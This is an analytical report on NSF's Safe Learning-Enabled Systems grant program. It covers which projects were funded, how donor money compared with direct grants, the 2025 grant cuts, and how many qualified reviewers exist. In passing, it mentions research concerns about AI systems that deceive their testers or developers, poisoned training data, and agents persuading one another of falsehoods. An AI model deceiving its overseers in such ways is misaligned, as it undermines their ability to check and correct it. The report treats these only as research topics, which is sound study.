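8 Foundation × $800,000 + 3 Synergy × $1,500,000 = $6.4 million + $4.5 million = $10.9 million

Other mixes are possible if some projects had smaller budgets, but at least three must have been Synergy awards, because with only two, the total would be at most $10.2 million. If the mix above is right, NSF made one fewer Synergy award than the four it planned and spent an extra $900,000 to fund three more Foundation projects than planned. That would make sense if the program officers had several good small proposals just below the funding cutoff.

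NSF has to commit its money by set dates, and its program officers are under pressure to do so. That alone could explain why the program spent its full $10 million, whatever the quality of the proposals. It does not explain the extra $900,000 as easily, unless CISE had money left over from other programs at the end of the year. On balance, the first round is mild evidence that NSF had at least 11 proposals it wanted to fund, but hardly any evidence about whether it had 20.

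The clues mostly suggest that the funded projects had limited relevance to the donors' aim. Alur and colleagues held their 2025 workshop partly because safety is harder to define for chatbots than for robots. They invited a broader pool of AI safety researchers to join the SLES grantees, which suggests that the grantees did not already cover the field. Only two of NSF's 11 summaries of the first-round projects focus on generative AI.

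But the awards are a poor guide to what applicants proposed. Dozens of teams may have proposed to study deception or the inner workings of language models, and reviewers may have preferred projects that offered firmer guarantees. In that case, the donors could have asked for different review criteria next time. Or almost nobody may have proposed such work, and new criteria would have left NSF with very little to choose from. The donors' observers would have known which was true, but the public does not.

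### The next fifty proposals

A larger program would have to fund projects that NSF turned down or never received. The winners of a small competition are weak evidence of how good those projects would be, because NSF picked the proposals it judged best.

NSF's 11 first-round awards, its press release and Littman's praise for some fantastic proposals don't show how many other projects were worth funding. If 50 projects had competed and reviewers had considered 35 of them worth funding, NSF could have tripled the program without lowering its standards. If reviewers had considered only 12 worth funding, NSF would have run out of good projects after one more award.

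NSF may not have had fifty more projects to fund. If it funded first-round proposals at CISE's overall rate of 22%, it turned down only 39, so even funding every applicant would not have added fifty projects. If it funded them at the 14.9% rate of Littman's division, it turned down 63, and funding fifty of those would have meant accepting all but 13 applicants. NSF would have had much choice only if its funding rate was very low, around 10%.

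Reviewers cannot rank proposals precisely, so the first few below the funding line were probably about as good as the last few above it. This supports a modest expansion, perhaps to 15 or 20 awards, but it is no reason to fund the fiftieth project on the list. A bigger program would also attract new applicants. Some strong researchers may have skipped SLES because applying did not seem worth the effort for nine awards a year, and others may have needed more than 88 days to form a team. CISE has a large community to draw on, since Littman's division alone reviewed more than 2,000 proposals in 2024.

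However, the extra applicants might be worse than the first ones. Researchers who already worked on safety had the most reason to apply in 2023 and the least trouble writing a suitable proposal. To spend a budget several times larger, NSF would have to attract researchers further from the subject, who would be the most tempted to relabel existing work. The second round could have helped to show whether enough of them would do useful safety research. If most of its strong proposals came from new teams, the supply of good proposals was growing, but if most were revisions of proposals rejected in the first round, NSF may already have been close to the limit of that supply.

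### What NSF could publish

NSF could answer most of these questions without naming a single unsuccessful applicant. It agreed to give Amazon the number of proposals in each rating category for the fairness program, so it can compile totals of this kind. The most useful figures for SLES, given separately for the two deadlines, would be:

- the number of projects and the number of proposals, with linked proposals counted both ways and Foundation and Synergy listed separately
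- how many proposals NSF returned without review, and why
- the spread of reviewers' ratings for funded and unfunded projects
- the number of unfunded projects that panels placed in the top two groups, and how much money they requested
- the share of second-round projects that were revisions of first-round ones
- the subjects of all projects, funded or not, including how many dealt with language models or with systems that pursue unintended objectives

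## What was funded and what came of it

NSF funded about 20 SLES projects. More than half deal with robots, vehicles or power grids, and three deal with language models or other large AI models. None appears to focus on dangers that arise only with highly capable AI.

NSF named the 11 first-round projects in its October 2023 announcement. ASSET Center's *NSF Workshop on the Science of Safe AI*, the agenda of a February 2025 workshop, helps identify the second-round projects. It lists 21 short talks by SLES researchers, 12 of which match first-round projects. The other nine probably come from the second round, in which NSF had planned about nine awards, and other records date four of them to 2024. The list could still be missing a project or two, since Princeton's first-round project had no talk and a second-round team could also have skipped the session.

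### How the projects divide

A simple rule sorts the projects by the kind of system they try to make safe. Each project goes into the first group that fits:

1. Highly capable AI: the main question arises only, or mostly, because a system is very capable, such as whether it deceives the people testing it.
2. Generative models: the methods are for language models, other generative models or the large pre-trained models that developers adapt to many uses.
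3. Physical systems: the main application or test is a robot, a vehicle, a power grid or something similar.
4. General reliability: everything else.

| Group | Round | Project | Institutions | Published amount |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generative models | 1 | A Theoretical Lens on Generative AI Safety | Harvard | – |
| Generative models | 1 | Safety Constraints in AI-based Sequential Generation | UCLA, Illinois | – |
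| Generative models | 2 | Efficient Model Editing | Illinois | – |
| Physical systems | 1 | Vision-Based Safety Supervisor | Princeton | – |
| Physical systems | 1 | Learning-Enabled Power Systems | Virginia Tech, UC Berkeley | – |
| Physical systems | 1 | Specification-guided Safe Reinforcement Learning | Pennsylvania | – |
| Physical systems | 1 | Guaranteed Tubes for Safe Learning | Illinois, South Carolina | – |
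| Physical systems | 1 | Bridging Offline Design and Online Adaptation | Pennsylvania, UC Berkeley | – |
| Physical systems | 1 | CRASH (stress tests for self-driving software) | Virginia | – |
| Physical systems | 1 | Qualitative and Quantitative Safety Assessment | Nebraska, Augusta | up to $400,000 |
| Physical systems | 2 | Model-based and Model-free Learning | Cornell, Georgia Tech | $400,000 (Georgia Tech) |
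| Physical systems | 2 | Safe Multi-Agent Systems | Southern California | – |
| Physical systems | 2 | Robot-Assisted Aging-in-Place | New Hampshire | $1,499,417 |
| Physical systems | 2 | Testing Multi-module Autonomous Vehicles | Purdue, George Mason | – |
| General reliability | 1 | Safety-Aware Learning in the Wild | Wisconsin | – |
| General reliability | 1 | Safe Distributional Reinforcement Learning | Michigan, Arizona State, Ohio State | $750,000 (Arizona State) |
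| General reliability | 2 | Safe Reward and Policy Learning | Utah | $439,425 |
| General reliability | 2 | NetSafe (graph neural networks) | Illinois | $800,000 |
| General reliability | 2 | Aligning Agent and Human Norms | Oregon State | – |
| General reliability | 2 | Long-Term Safety for Human-AI Ecosystem | Ohio State | – |

The projects at Southern California and Oregon State, and Ohio State's project on human-AI ecosystems, are classified here based on little more than the title of a talk. The Southern California project is grouped with the physical systems because "multi-agent systems" in control research usually means teams of robots or vehicles.

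NSF's first-round announcement gave only the $10.9 million total, but some individual award amounts are public. University of New Hampshire's *Learning Safe Policy from Human Demonstrations to Support Robot-Assisted Aging-in-Place* lists an award of $1,499,417, just under the program's $1.5 million limit. Adams (2024) reported in *Illinois team receives NSF grant for safe graph neural networks* that the NetSafe team received $800,000, the maximum for a Foundation project. Brown, at Utah, lists $439,425 for 2024 to 2027. Arizona State University's *Safe Distributional-Reinforcement-Learning-Enabled Systems* and Georgia Tech's *AE Professor’s Research Aims to Improve Decision-Making in Artificial Intelligence* each give one university's share of an award. FindGrants, a grant-listing site, shows up to $400,000 for the Nebraska–Augusta project, which may also be one partner's share.

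These amounts cover only about a fifth of the program, so the dollar totals below assume that each project received the average for its round. That average is $10.9 million divided by 11 projects in the first round, and the planned $10 million divided by nine projects in the second.

| Group | First round | Second round | Total | Estimated money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physical systems | 7 | 4 | 11 | $11.4 million |
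| General reliability | 2 | 4 | 6 | $6.4 million |
| Generative models | 2 | 1 | 3 | $3.1 million |
| Highly capable AI | 0 | 0 | 0 | $0 |

The estimate for generative models could be far off, because it covers only three projects. But even if all three had received the maximum Synergy award, they would have received $4.5 million, or 22% of the money.

### Two borderline cases

The Utah project is about systems that learn what people want from human feedback. Such a system builds a reward function, a formula that scores outcomes, and acts to get a high score. If it learns the wrong formula, it can competently pursue the wrong goal. Brown (2025), in *High-Confidence Guarantees for Safe Reward and Policy Learning Under Uncertainty*, calls this the alignment problem. Brown sets three research goals: limits on how badly a system could perform after learning from feedback, which hold with a stated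 probability; "unit tests" that check whether a system's goals match a person's; and ways to act well while the right reward function is uncertain.

That is alignment research by almost any definition, but it is in the general group because the problem also arises with a simple household robot, and Brown's related work appeared at a conference on human-robot interaction. A donor worried about advanced AI could reasonably consider it relevant, along with Oregon State's project on matching an agent's behavior to human norms.

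The model-editing project at Illinois is harder to place, and its link to safety is less direct. Zhao (2025), in *Efficient Model Editing for Safe Information Localization and Stitching*, starts from a pre-trained model with weights θ_pre, the numbers that determine its behavior. Training it further on task i gives new weights θ_i. The difference between the two is a "task vector":

τ_i = θ_i − θ_pre

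A developer can combine several specialized models by adding their task vectors to the original weights, with shares α_i that sum to 1:

θ_merged = θ_pre + Σ α_i τ_i

Zhao then looks for a small part of each vector that produces most of its effect. If that succeeds, developers might be able to add or remove one behavior without retraining the whole model, which would help if the behavior were dangerous. But Zhao introduces the technique as a way to give one model several abilities. The project is in the generative group because it concerns large pre-trained models, though the same arithmetic works on a model that only classifies images.

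### What abstracts leave out

Applicants write abstracts to match the solicitation. The short abstract for Georgia Tech's part of its project with Cornell, on the CPS-VO page *Improving Safety by Synthesizing Interacting Model-based and Model-free Learning Approaches*, uses NSF's phrase "anomalous and unsafe behavior" four times. The team's slides of the same title (Malikopoulos and Vamvoudakis, 2025) are more informative, describing a monitor designed before deployment and a learning method for use during operation that is guaranteed to settle within a time fixed in advance.

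The word "safety" also has a broad meaning. In *NetSafe*, Tong and He (2025) define it as assured performance despite disturbances and changes in the data. They study graph neural networks, which make predictions about connected things, such as accounts in a payment network. Under this definition, safety is close to ordinary accuracy under difficult conditions, which is still worth having. The skeptics of 2022 would probably have called this relabeling, though NSF explicitly welcomed robustness research in its solicitation.

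An abstract also can't show whether a team would have done the work anyway. Several teams had collaborated before SLES. According to Tucker, the South Carolina partner in the Guaranteed Tubes project was a former postdoc of the lead researcher at Illinois. Existing teams can prepare a proposal quickly, which mattered because applicants had 88 days, but they are also the most likely to have had similar research under way.

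### Inside the projects

Harvard's project comes closest to the donors' concerns. Its full title ends in "Near and Long Term", and according to NSF's summary, it will provide mathematical assurances that systems such as ChatGPT will not stray from their intended behavior. The project is in the generative group because the summary has no mention of dangers specific to more capable systems.

Hanlin Zhang gave the project's talk at the 2025 workshop, "The Impossibility of Strong Watermarking". A watermark is a hidden statistical pattern in a model's output, such as a slight preference for certain words, that lets the developer recognize the text later. A strong watermark would survive any change that doesn't make the text worse. The proof uses an attacker with two tools, one that makes small random changes to a text and one that judges whether the result is still good. The attacker changes the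 text repeatedly, keeping only the good versions. Eventually the text is close to a random choice from all the good answers to the same question, and hardly any of those carry the watermark. The attacker doesn't need to know the secret key or even which watermark the developer used.

This result is useful to anyone who hopes to use watermarks to identify AI-written text, but it is weaker evidence for SLES. Zhang and colleagues first posted the proof in November 2023, within days of NSF's announcement, so they must have done most of the work before the grant. The proof also concerns a human attacker, which makes it look much like the security research that the solicitation excluded.

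One of the two University of Pennsylvania projects, led by Nikolai Matni, will use a four-legged robot on a simulated search-and-rescue mission. The team first trains the robot on varied environments and on the worst conditions it can foresee (Mallon, 2023, *GRASP Faculty Members Awarded Two Inaugural NSF SLES Grants*). After deployment, the robot has to recognize situations unlike those in its training and decide how much risk to take to learn about them. What it learns goes into the next round of training. Matni also wants a mathematical measure of how "safety-rich" data is, because one slip on an oily patch may teach a robot much more about safety than hours of walking on flat ground.

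Matni told Mallon that the team applied NSF's term "end-to-end" to the process of designing and deploying a system, rather than to the system as a whole. Reviewers evidently accepted this, which suggests applicants could adapt the solicitation's terms to their own approach. At the workshop, Matni reported that training a controller on randomly varied versions of a system uses data efficiently when the real system is unknown.

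Pennsylvania's other project, led by Rajeev Alur, aims to train a kitchen robot to cook pasta and set a table. The researchers write instructions in a logical language, specifying the order of steps and what must never happen. The robot learns from pictures what phrases like "boil water" or "don't spill" mean. The "conformal" in the project's title refers to a statistical method that replaces a single guess with a set of possible answers, large enough to contain the right one in, say, 95% of cases. The guarantee holds only if new cases resemble those used to set its size. Because real kitchens vary, the team also plans monitors that let the robot check its own work, and Mallon describes test kitchens designed to expose the robot's failures in the laboratory before it is used in homes.

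The Nebraska–Augusta team is extending temporal logic, a notation for requirements about time, such as "the car stays a meter away from cyclists for the next ten seconds". Ordinary checks of such rules give a yes or no, but the team's version can also calculate how likely the car is to keep the rule when its sensors and surroundings are uncertain. According to the abstract on FindGrants, the researchers plan to test the method on small self-driving cars. Dung Hoang Tran presented the new logic at the workshop, so the team had developed at least part of what it promised within about 16 months. The team's funding runs until July 2027.

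### What a donor's dollar added

Let a be the share of the program's $20 million that went to relevant research, and b the share of NSF's own $15 million that would have gone to relevant research anyway. SLES then contained 20a million dollars of relevant research, and NSF would have paid for 15b million of it without the donors. Dividing the difference by the donors' $5 million gives the relevant research that each of their dollars added:

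(20a − 15b) ÷ 5 = 4a − 3b

This equals a + 3(a − b). The first term is what the donor's own dollar bought, and the second is the NSF money that the partnership redirected toward relevant work. If the donors did not change how NSF spent its own money, then a equals b and each of their dollars added only a.

A direct grant scores 1 if it is fully relevant and would not have happened otherwise. The NSF route matches direct grants of the same quality when a is 25% and b is zero. The table applies the formula to four definitions of relevance, using project counts to estimate shares of the money.

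| What counts as relevant | a | If b is zero | If b is half of a | If b equals a |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generative models | 15% | 0.60 | 0.38 | 0.15 |
| Generative models plus the Utah and Oregon State projects | 25% | 1.00 | 0.63 | 0.25 |
| Generative models plus all general reliability | 45% | 1.80 | 1.13 | 0.45 |
| Everything | 100% | 4.00 | 2.50 | 1.00 |

If only the three generative projects count as relevant, direct grants would have added more relevant research per donor dollar. Even if all three had received the maximum award, a would be 22.5% and each donor dollar given through the NSF would have added at most 90 cents of relevant research. If all the reliability work counts too, the NSF route would have added more than direct grants as long as b is below about 27%.

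A broader definition of relevance makes the donors' money look more productive, but it also raises b, because NSF already paid for a lot of research on safe robots and vehicles. A list of research posters on CPS-VO includes "Safe Learning-Enabled Cyberphysical Systems", an NSF project at Northeastern University whose award number dates the proposal to fiscal 2020. The list also shows earlier NSF grants to two SLES researchers, Madhur Behl for safe autonomous systems and Weiming Xiang for trustworthy upgrades of systems that rely on machine learning. Some of the $15 million would probably have gone to similar projects even without the donors.

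For generative models, b was probably low in 2023, but a was low too. If a was between 15% and 25% and b was no higher than 10%, each donor dollar added between 30 cents and a dollar of relevant research. The donors would probably have gotten more for their money from well-chosen direct grants.

There is a serious argument for counting some of the work on physical systems. Alur and colleagues cite a 2024 proposal for "guaranteed safe AI", which would use formal verification to keep even very powerful systems within set limits. If that approach works, researchers who now verify drones are developing skills that will be needed for advanced AI. But Alur and colleagues also write that formal verification scales badly and that strong guarantees for language models are hard to get in practice. A donor's view of the physical-systems projects should depend largely on whether that problem looks solvable.

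The formula also assumes that the donors contributed only $5 million. Open Philanthropy's grant page lists that amount and no other payment. The solicitation names Good Ventures as a separate partner, but Good Ventures supplies the money for Open Philanthropy's grants, so both names probably refer to the same $5 million. If the donors paid $10 million of the $20 million, the formula becomes 2a − b, and the relevant share must be at least 50% for the NSF route to match direct grants.

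Direct grants may not deserve full credit either, since some recipients would have found other money. If only 60% of directly funded research was additional, the NSF route would match direct grants at a relevant share of 15%, again assuming b is zero.

### Does recruiting academics change the result?

Supporters of the NSF route can reply that the formula leaves out the route's main benefit: a grant may lead an established professor to work on safety for decades and teach it to students. This benefit doesn't depend on whether the professor's first project is about drones or chatbots.

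Under the formula, if each donor dollar added 60 cents of relevant research, recruitment would have to be worth the other 40 cents. Across $5 million, that is $2 million, or roughly the cost of two average SLES projects. A few productive researchers recruited to the field could be worth that much.

There are some signs of a shift toward language models. Alur and colleagues report that most SLES researchers come from control theory, formal methods or the study of cyber-physical systems, in which software controls machinery. But one poster at the workshop was about tricking robots that take orders from language models. George Pappas, a leader of the four-legged robot project, co-wrote that research, although the agenda does not link it to the SLES grant. It would take several years of publications to show whether many grantees made this shift and stayed with it.

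The donors could also recruit academics without NSF. In January 2024, three months after the first SLES awards, Open Philanthropy recommended $1 million for Martin Wattenberg and Fernanda Viégas at Harvard. According to Good Ventures' *Harvard University — AI Interpretability, Controllability, and Safety Research*, they would study how far language models form internal models of their users and of themselves as distinct agents. The grant cost about as much as an average SLES project, and its subject was much closer to the donors' concerns. The recruitment argument is therefore strongest for professors whom a foundation would not have found or who would have refused its money.

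### The workshop and its research agenda

About 80 people took part in the workshop, including invited specialists in machine-learning theory and language models. Alur organized it, and Littman gave one of the opening speeches.

The participants defined safety differently. For some it meant a drone that never hits the ceiling, for others a system that withstands attack, and for others a system that can explain its behavior to the people around it. By the last definition, a model that gives a correct answer for the wrong reasons is unsafe. The participants agreed that safety depends on context. A robot that spills water in a laboratory is a nuisance, but the same spill could injure someone who needs care at home.

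The funded researchers acknowledged the limits of their methods. Testing can't prove that a system is safe. Probabilistic guarantees can miss rare events and depend on assumptions about future inputs that may be wrong. Planning for every conceivable worst case can make a system so cautious that it becomes less safe.

The resulting agenda is much broader than the funded projects. One of the four working groups dealt entirely with attacks and defenses, which the SLES solicitation had mostly ruled out. The group recommended research on poisoned training data for robots and AI agents, groups of AI agents that persuade one another of falsehoods, and models that reason at length before acting. This supports the recruitment argument, since control and verification researchers helped write an agenda that includes language models and agents. But the agenda contains little about systems that might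 deceive their own developers, and it reflects the views of the invited specialists as well as the grantees.

Alur and colleagues concluded that a research program on AI safety would help specialists from different fields work together. By the time they published this in June 2025, NSF was canceling grants on a large scale.

### The 2025 cuts and the end of the program

NSF had terminated 1,752 grants worth $1.4 billion by May 21, 2025, according to COSSA's *NSF Releases List of Terminated Grants*. Nearly half were in STEM education. AERA's *NSF Continues Grant Terminations* (2025) reports that nearly 200 belonged to Harvard, as part of a general termination of the university's grants. Sundar reported in the Harvard Crimson that more than 100 Harvard researchers received termination notices in one day. If Harvard's SLES award was still running, it was probably among the terminated grants,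 but these totals do not identify individual projects. In September 2025, a federal judge ruled the cuts to Harvard's research funding unlawful.

NSF suspended about 300 of UCLA's grants in July 2025, and a federal judge ordered the agency to restore them in August. It is unclear whether UCLA's SLES award was one of them.

UC Berkeley, a partner in two first-round projects, also had grants suspended in April 2026. Grant Witness (2026), a project that tracks disruptions to research grants, counted 18 suspended grants, including two that NSF had terminated in 2025 and a court had restored. Suspensions do not appear in public grant records, and NSF had not updated its list of terminated grants since June 2025, so an SLES project could have lost its funding without public notice.

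Four of the 11 first-round projects had a partner at Harvard, UCLA or Berkeley. Harvard and UCLA led the only two projects on generative AI, so the work closest to the donors' aims was at universities the government singled out. Direct grants from a foundation would not have carried this risk.

NSF never held a third SLES competition, and neither the agency nor the donors appear to have explained why. The simplest explanation is that NSF had offered money for two fiscal years and spent it. The donors may also have been disappointed by the projects, or NSF may have had other priorities. The 2025 cuts are unlikely to be the original cause, because a yearly schedule would have required a third deadline around January 2025 and an announcement by about October 2024, months before the cuts began.

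## Finding qualified reviewers

NSF needed several dozen reviewers for each SLES round, and many of the people who knew the subject best were likely to apply. The first round took 210 to 311 reviews if 50 to 74 projects competed and each received 4.2 reviews, the CISE average in fiscal 2021. If each reviewer handled eight proposals, NSF needed 26 to 39 reviewers. NSF keeps reviewers' names confidential, so the public can't check how many of them worked on AI safety.

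### How a program officer fills a panel

According to NSF (2017), program officers find reviewers through their own contacts, the papers a proposal cites, recent publications, conference talks, databases and recommendations. These methods work best in a field with established journals. Alignment researchers often publish in online forums or on company websites, so a program officer from robotics or networking could easily miss some of the best-qualified people.

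The program officer also has to avoid conflicts of interest. In general, reviewers can't judge a proposal from their own university, from their former doctoral adviser or student, or from anyone they have written a paper with in the past 48 months. A panelist with a conflict over one proposal leaves the room while it is discussed and can usually judge the rest. Researchers with a proposal in the competition normally can't sit on its panels. SLES applicants had to list everyone involved in their project, including postdocs and members of advisory committees, and NSF used the lists when choosing reviewers.

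Panels alone reviewed 91% of CISE's proposals in fiscal 2021, while 6% went to both a panel and ad hoc reviewers (Rissi, 2023, *Merit Review Process*). Panels are faster. In 2016, NSF processed 80% of panel-only proposals within six months, compared with 61% of those that had only ad hoc reviews. But a program officer can match an ad hoc reviewer more closely to a proposal, and ad hoc reviewers have much less to read.

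The SLES solicitation allowed both panel and individual review, and combining them would have suited the program. A panel of experts in machine learning, control and verification could have compared all the proposals, while a specialist in deceptive models read only the two or three on that subject.

Eight proposals per panel is a reasonable estimate of a panelist's workload. In fiscal 2015, 13,704 people filled 16,255 panelist positions (NSF 2016). The following year, panel-only review produced 113,458 written reviews, or about seven per position if the number of positions stayed the same. The true figure is probably higher, because panelists also reviewed proposals that had ad hoc reviews. In a 2015 trial, one of the CISE divisions that later ran SLES gave its panels an average of nine proposals or fewer, and every panelist read all of them.

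Each review takes an average of seven hours, according to NSF's 2019 survey of more than 26,000 applicants and reviewers, which Bowman, in *Initial survey invitation (control)*, summarizes. Bell (2022), in *Remote Versus In-Person Merit Review Panels*, gives the pay as $200 a day for virtual panelists, however many proposals they read. For eight reviews and a two-day virtual meeting, that works out to:

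8 × 7 hours + 16 hours = 72 hours

2 × $200 ÷ 72 hours = about $5.60 an hour

Panelists who travel receive $480 a day, though the extra money presumably has to cover a hotel and meals, so pay is not a strong reason to review. According to Bell, panelists also benefit by learning what makes a strong proposal and by meeting program officers. Those benefits give a young professor a good reason to accept, but they matter much less to a company researcher whose employer could not have applied to SLES anyway.

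The 2021 digest of merit review statistics does not include the share of review invitations that researchers decline, so the acceptance rates in the calculations below are assumptions.

### Reviews across the agency

| Fiscal year | Proposals | Reviews | Reviews per proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 47,017 | 178,907 | 3.8 |
| 2021 | 43,606 | 169,911 | 4.0 |
| 2023 | 38,342 | about 180,000 | about 4.7 |
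| 2024 | about 40,000 | 187,829 | about 4.7 |
| 2025 | 43,532 | 197,242 | about 4.5 |

The averages for 2016 and 2021 leave out proposals that had no outside review. The averages for later years are total reviews divided by total proposals, so part of the apparent increase may come from different counting. The 2023 row shows that NSF made 11,058 new awards from 38,342 proposals. That funding rate, about 29%, is firmer than the earlier estimate of 26%.

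About 31,000 people served as NSF reviewers in 2023, averaging just under six reviews each. If a review still takes seven hours, the reviews NSF collected in 2025 took about 1.4 million hours, or the work of nearly 700 people working full time for a year. SLES needed only a tiny fraction of that time, but very few of the 31,000 reviewers could judge some of the subjects it covered.

### The National Science Board's report

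The National Science Board, which sets NSF's policies, began examining the agency's whole merit review process in 2023. It released its report, *Merit Review for a Changing Landscape*, on December 17, 2025, according to COSSA's *National Science Board Releases Anticipated Merit Review Report*.

In its summary, *Policy Recommendations* (2025), the National Science Board calls for reviewers from more parts of industry, more kinds of institutions and more regions, and NSF (2025) adds venture capital to the list. The summary contains no finding on reviewers' hours or workload. Recruiting from industry would help a future safety program because many alignment researchers work for AI companies, but it would not give those researchers more time to review.

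NSF's managers were more direct about the burden in a memo to staff that same month. They wrote that growing demands on reviewers could make getting three reviews "time prohibitive" for some proposals, and they cut the minimum to two. AI safety has a small research community and involves rapidly developing technology. Early in 2026, the agency told the Board that it had trouble recruiting reviewers in both kinds of field, FASEB's *Washington Update* reports.

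In the Board's survey of NSF staff, 96% thought it was clear how to assess intellectual merit, but only 53% thought it was clear how to assess broader impacts, and 61% gave more weight to intellectual merit. This matters for the SLES donors because the program had no criterion for how much a project would reduce the dangers of advanced AI, so a reviewer who cared about this would probably have discussed it under broader impacts.

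### How many people could judge the proposals?

SLES could draw most of its reviewers from older fields. Experts in formal verification can tell whether a proposed proof would establish what the applicant promises. Control theorists can assess a method for keeping a drone within safe limits, and roboticists can judge whether a laboratory test resembles real use.

There were plenty of qualified reviewers. CISE collected 17.5% of NSF's reviews in 2021. If it used the same share of NSF's 31,000 reviewers in 2023, it had about 5,400. Even if only one in ten worked in verification, control or robotics, the program officers could choose from about 540 people.

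Far fewer researchers specialized in language-model deception, the inner workings of neural networks, or supervising systems more capable than their supervisors. *Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers* (McAleese, 2022) put the number of full-time technical AI safety researchers at about 300 worldwide. A September 2025 update raised the estimate to about 600.

Many of these people work abroad or are too junior to judge a million-dollar proposal. On the other hand, a count of full-time safety researchers is likely to miss professors who spend only part of their time on the subject. Suppose that 60% of the 600 work in the US, that half of those have enough experience, and that the count missed 120 qualified academics:

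600 × 60% × 50% + 120 = 300

Perhaps 120 of the 300 work for companies and 180 for universities or nonprofits. The same method gives about 150 people for the 2022 estimate if the number of missed academics was also half as large. These shares are guesses, and the true number could easily be half or twice as large. The field has probably also grown since September 2025.

### A growing competition uses up its reviewers

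In a hypothetical new competition entirely about alignment, held with the pool of 300, each proposal would include two specialists from universities or nonprofits, who could then not serve as reviewers. NSF would want specialists to write two of the reviews of each proposal, and each reviewer would read eight proposals.

Conflicts of interest become more common as more people apply, because each new applicant has co-authors and colleagues who might otherwise have been reviewers. We assume that every 20 projects leave another 10% of the remaining specialists with too many conflicts to be useful. Of those still available, one in three academics and nonprofit researchers accepts the invitation to review, but only one in ten company researchers does.

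| Competing projects | Specialists who apply | Academic and nonprofit reviewers | Company reviewers | Total available | Needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 40 | 42 | 11 | 53 | 5 |
| 40 | 80 | 27 | 10 | 36 | 10 |
| 60 | 120 | 14 | 8 | 22 | 15 |
| 80 | 160 | 4 | 7 | 11 | 20 |

(The totals come from unrounded figures.)

With 60 projects, for example, 120 of the 180 academic and nonprofit specialists apply, which leaves 60. Conflicts rule out 30% of those, and a third of the remaining 42 accept, which gives NSF 14 reviewers from this group. When the competition grows from 20 projects to 80, NSF needs four times as many specialist reviewers but has about a fifth as many to choose from. The shortage begins at just under 70 projects, but would begin at about 37 with the smaller pool of 150.

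SLES makes this problem worse by limiting each person to one proposal. If five teams want the same specialist, they have to recruit five different people, none of whom can then review.

There were probably enough specialists to review SLES proposals. If ten of the first-round proposals were about alignment, they needed about 20 specialist reviews, which three people could have written. Program officers who did not know the field may still have found it hard to identify three suitable people. The number of specialists would become an obstacle if a donor paid for a much larger program devoted to alignment.

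Researchers abroad could relieve much of the shortage. Foreign universities could not submit SLES proposals, so their researchers would rarely have a proposal in the competition. By the assumptions above, about 120 experienced specialists work outside the US (half of 40% of 600). With 80 competing projects, conflicts of interest would rule out 40% of these specialists. If a third of the rest accepted, NSF would gain 24 reviewers, more than it needed. The gain would be smaller if many of them worked for companies, but even 12 would cover the gap. NSF has used virtual panels partly to make foreign reviewers easier to recruit (NSF 2016).

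### How far reviewers agree

Qualified reviewers often disagree about the same proposal, though they seem to become more consistent with experience, according to Mathematica's *A Review of Funder Instructions and Grant Reviewer Practices*, which NSF commissioned. Training might also help. Rissi reports that nearly all NSF reviewers thought the agency's orientation would be useful, but only about one in five had completed it.

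In the classic experiment, reported in *Chance and Consensus in Peer Review* (Cole, Cole and Simon, 1981), new reviewers rated 150 NSF proposals in chemical dynamics, economics and solid-state physics, half of which NSF had funded. Their ratings would have reversed about a quarter of NSF's decisions, compared with half if proposals had been chosen at random. Cole and colleagues concluded that whether a proposal was funded depended about equally on the quality of the proposal and applicant and on which reviewers happened to be chosen. They attributed most of the disagreement to honest differences among experts about what good science is.

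Those were established fields. Alignment researchers disagree about more basic questions, such as whether we can learn much about far more capable models by studying today's, so their reviews could depend more on luck.

*Low Agreement Among Reviewers Evaluating the Same NIH Grant Applications* (Pier et al., 2018) found even less agreement. The researchers recreated the review process of the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and had 43 reviewers assess 25 real applications between them. Ratings of the same application were no more alike than ratings of different ones. However, NIH had eventually funded all 25, so the study tested whether reviewers can rank good applications, which is harder than separating good ones from bad ones.

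That harder task matters most near the funding cutoff. According to Rissi, NSF turned down nearly 1,500 proposals in 2021 that were rated at least as high as the average funded proposal.

Using more reviewers reduces the effect of chance. If r is the correlation between two reviewers' ratings of the same proposals, the reliability of an average of n ratings is:

nr ÷ (1 + (n − 1)r)

With r at 0.2, for instance, two reviewers give a reliability of 0.33, four give 0.50 and ten give 0.71. But the formula measures only how closely the group's average score would match that of another group drawn from the same pool. If most of the pool are control theorists who think deception is far-fetched, adding more of them makes the average more consistent but not more correct. For SLES, the mix of specialists probably mattered more than the number of reviews.

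### Do scores predict good research?

The largest study on this point, Li and Agha's *Big Names or Big Ideas* (2015), is fairly encouraging. It followed more than 130,000 NIH grants made between 1980 and 2008. Grants whose applications scored one standard deviation worse produced 7% fewer publications and 15% fewer citations on average. The comparison controlled for applicants' earlier publications and grants, so the panels were not simply rewarding well-known names.

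Fang, Bowen and Casadevall (2016) reached a less favorable conclusion in *NIH Peer Review Percentile Scores Are Poorly Predictive of Grant Productivity*. They reanalyzed the 102,740 grants with scores in the top 20% and found that the scores were poor predictors of which grants would be most productive. Both results can be true, since reviewers may recognize weak proposals and still be unable to rank strong ones. A program that funds 15% of its applicants, as Littman's division did in 2024, has to choose mostly among strong proposals.

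Neither study could show whether panels would pick good safety research. NIH grants produce papers in large fields, where citations are a rough but usable measure of quality. In a young field, citations partly reflect how many people work on a topic. A drone paper may get more citations than a paper on deceptive models because more researchers work on drones.

Excluding reviewers with ties to applicants also removes useful expertise. Li (2017), in *Expertise Versus Bias in Evaluation*, found that NIH reviewers who worked in the same area as the applicants were better at telling good projects from bad ones, but also favored their own area. On balance, the benefit of their knowledge slightly outweighed the harm from their bias. In a field as small as alignment, where a strict rule can exclude most of the experts, this supports shortening NSF's 48-month exclusion of co-authors. The case for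 excluding reviewers from an applicant's own university is stronger, because they may benefit from the grant.

### The charge that panels favor established methods

Critics of peer review often say that panels prefer safe extensions of familiar work. The best evidence comes from an experiment in *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier* (Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues, 2016), which randomly assigned 15 of 150 medical research proposals to each of 142 evaluators. Highly novel proposals received lower scores. So did proposals close to the evaluator's own expertise, which fits poorly with Li's finding that reviewers favor their own area.

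Teplitskiy, Peng and colleagues (2022), in *Is Novel Research Worth Doing?*, found the opposite at scientific journals. Among more than 27,000 manuscripts submitted to 49 journals, the more novel ones, measured by how unusual the combinations of journals in their references were, were more likely to be accepted. But journal reviewers see finished results, while a grant panel has to decide whether to fund research that may fail. Authors may also submit their most original work to prestigious journals. The experiment is closer to NSF's situation, and its random assignment makes it more convincing, though it covered a single competition in another field.

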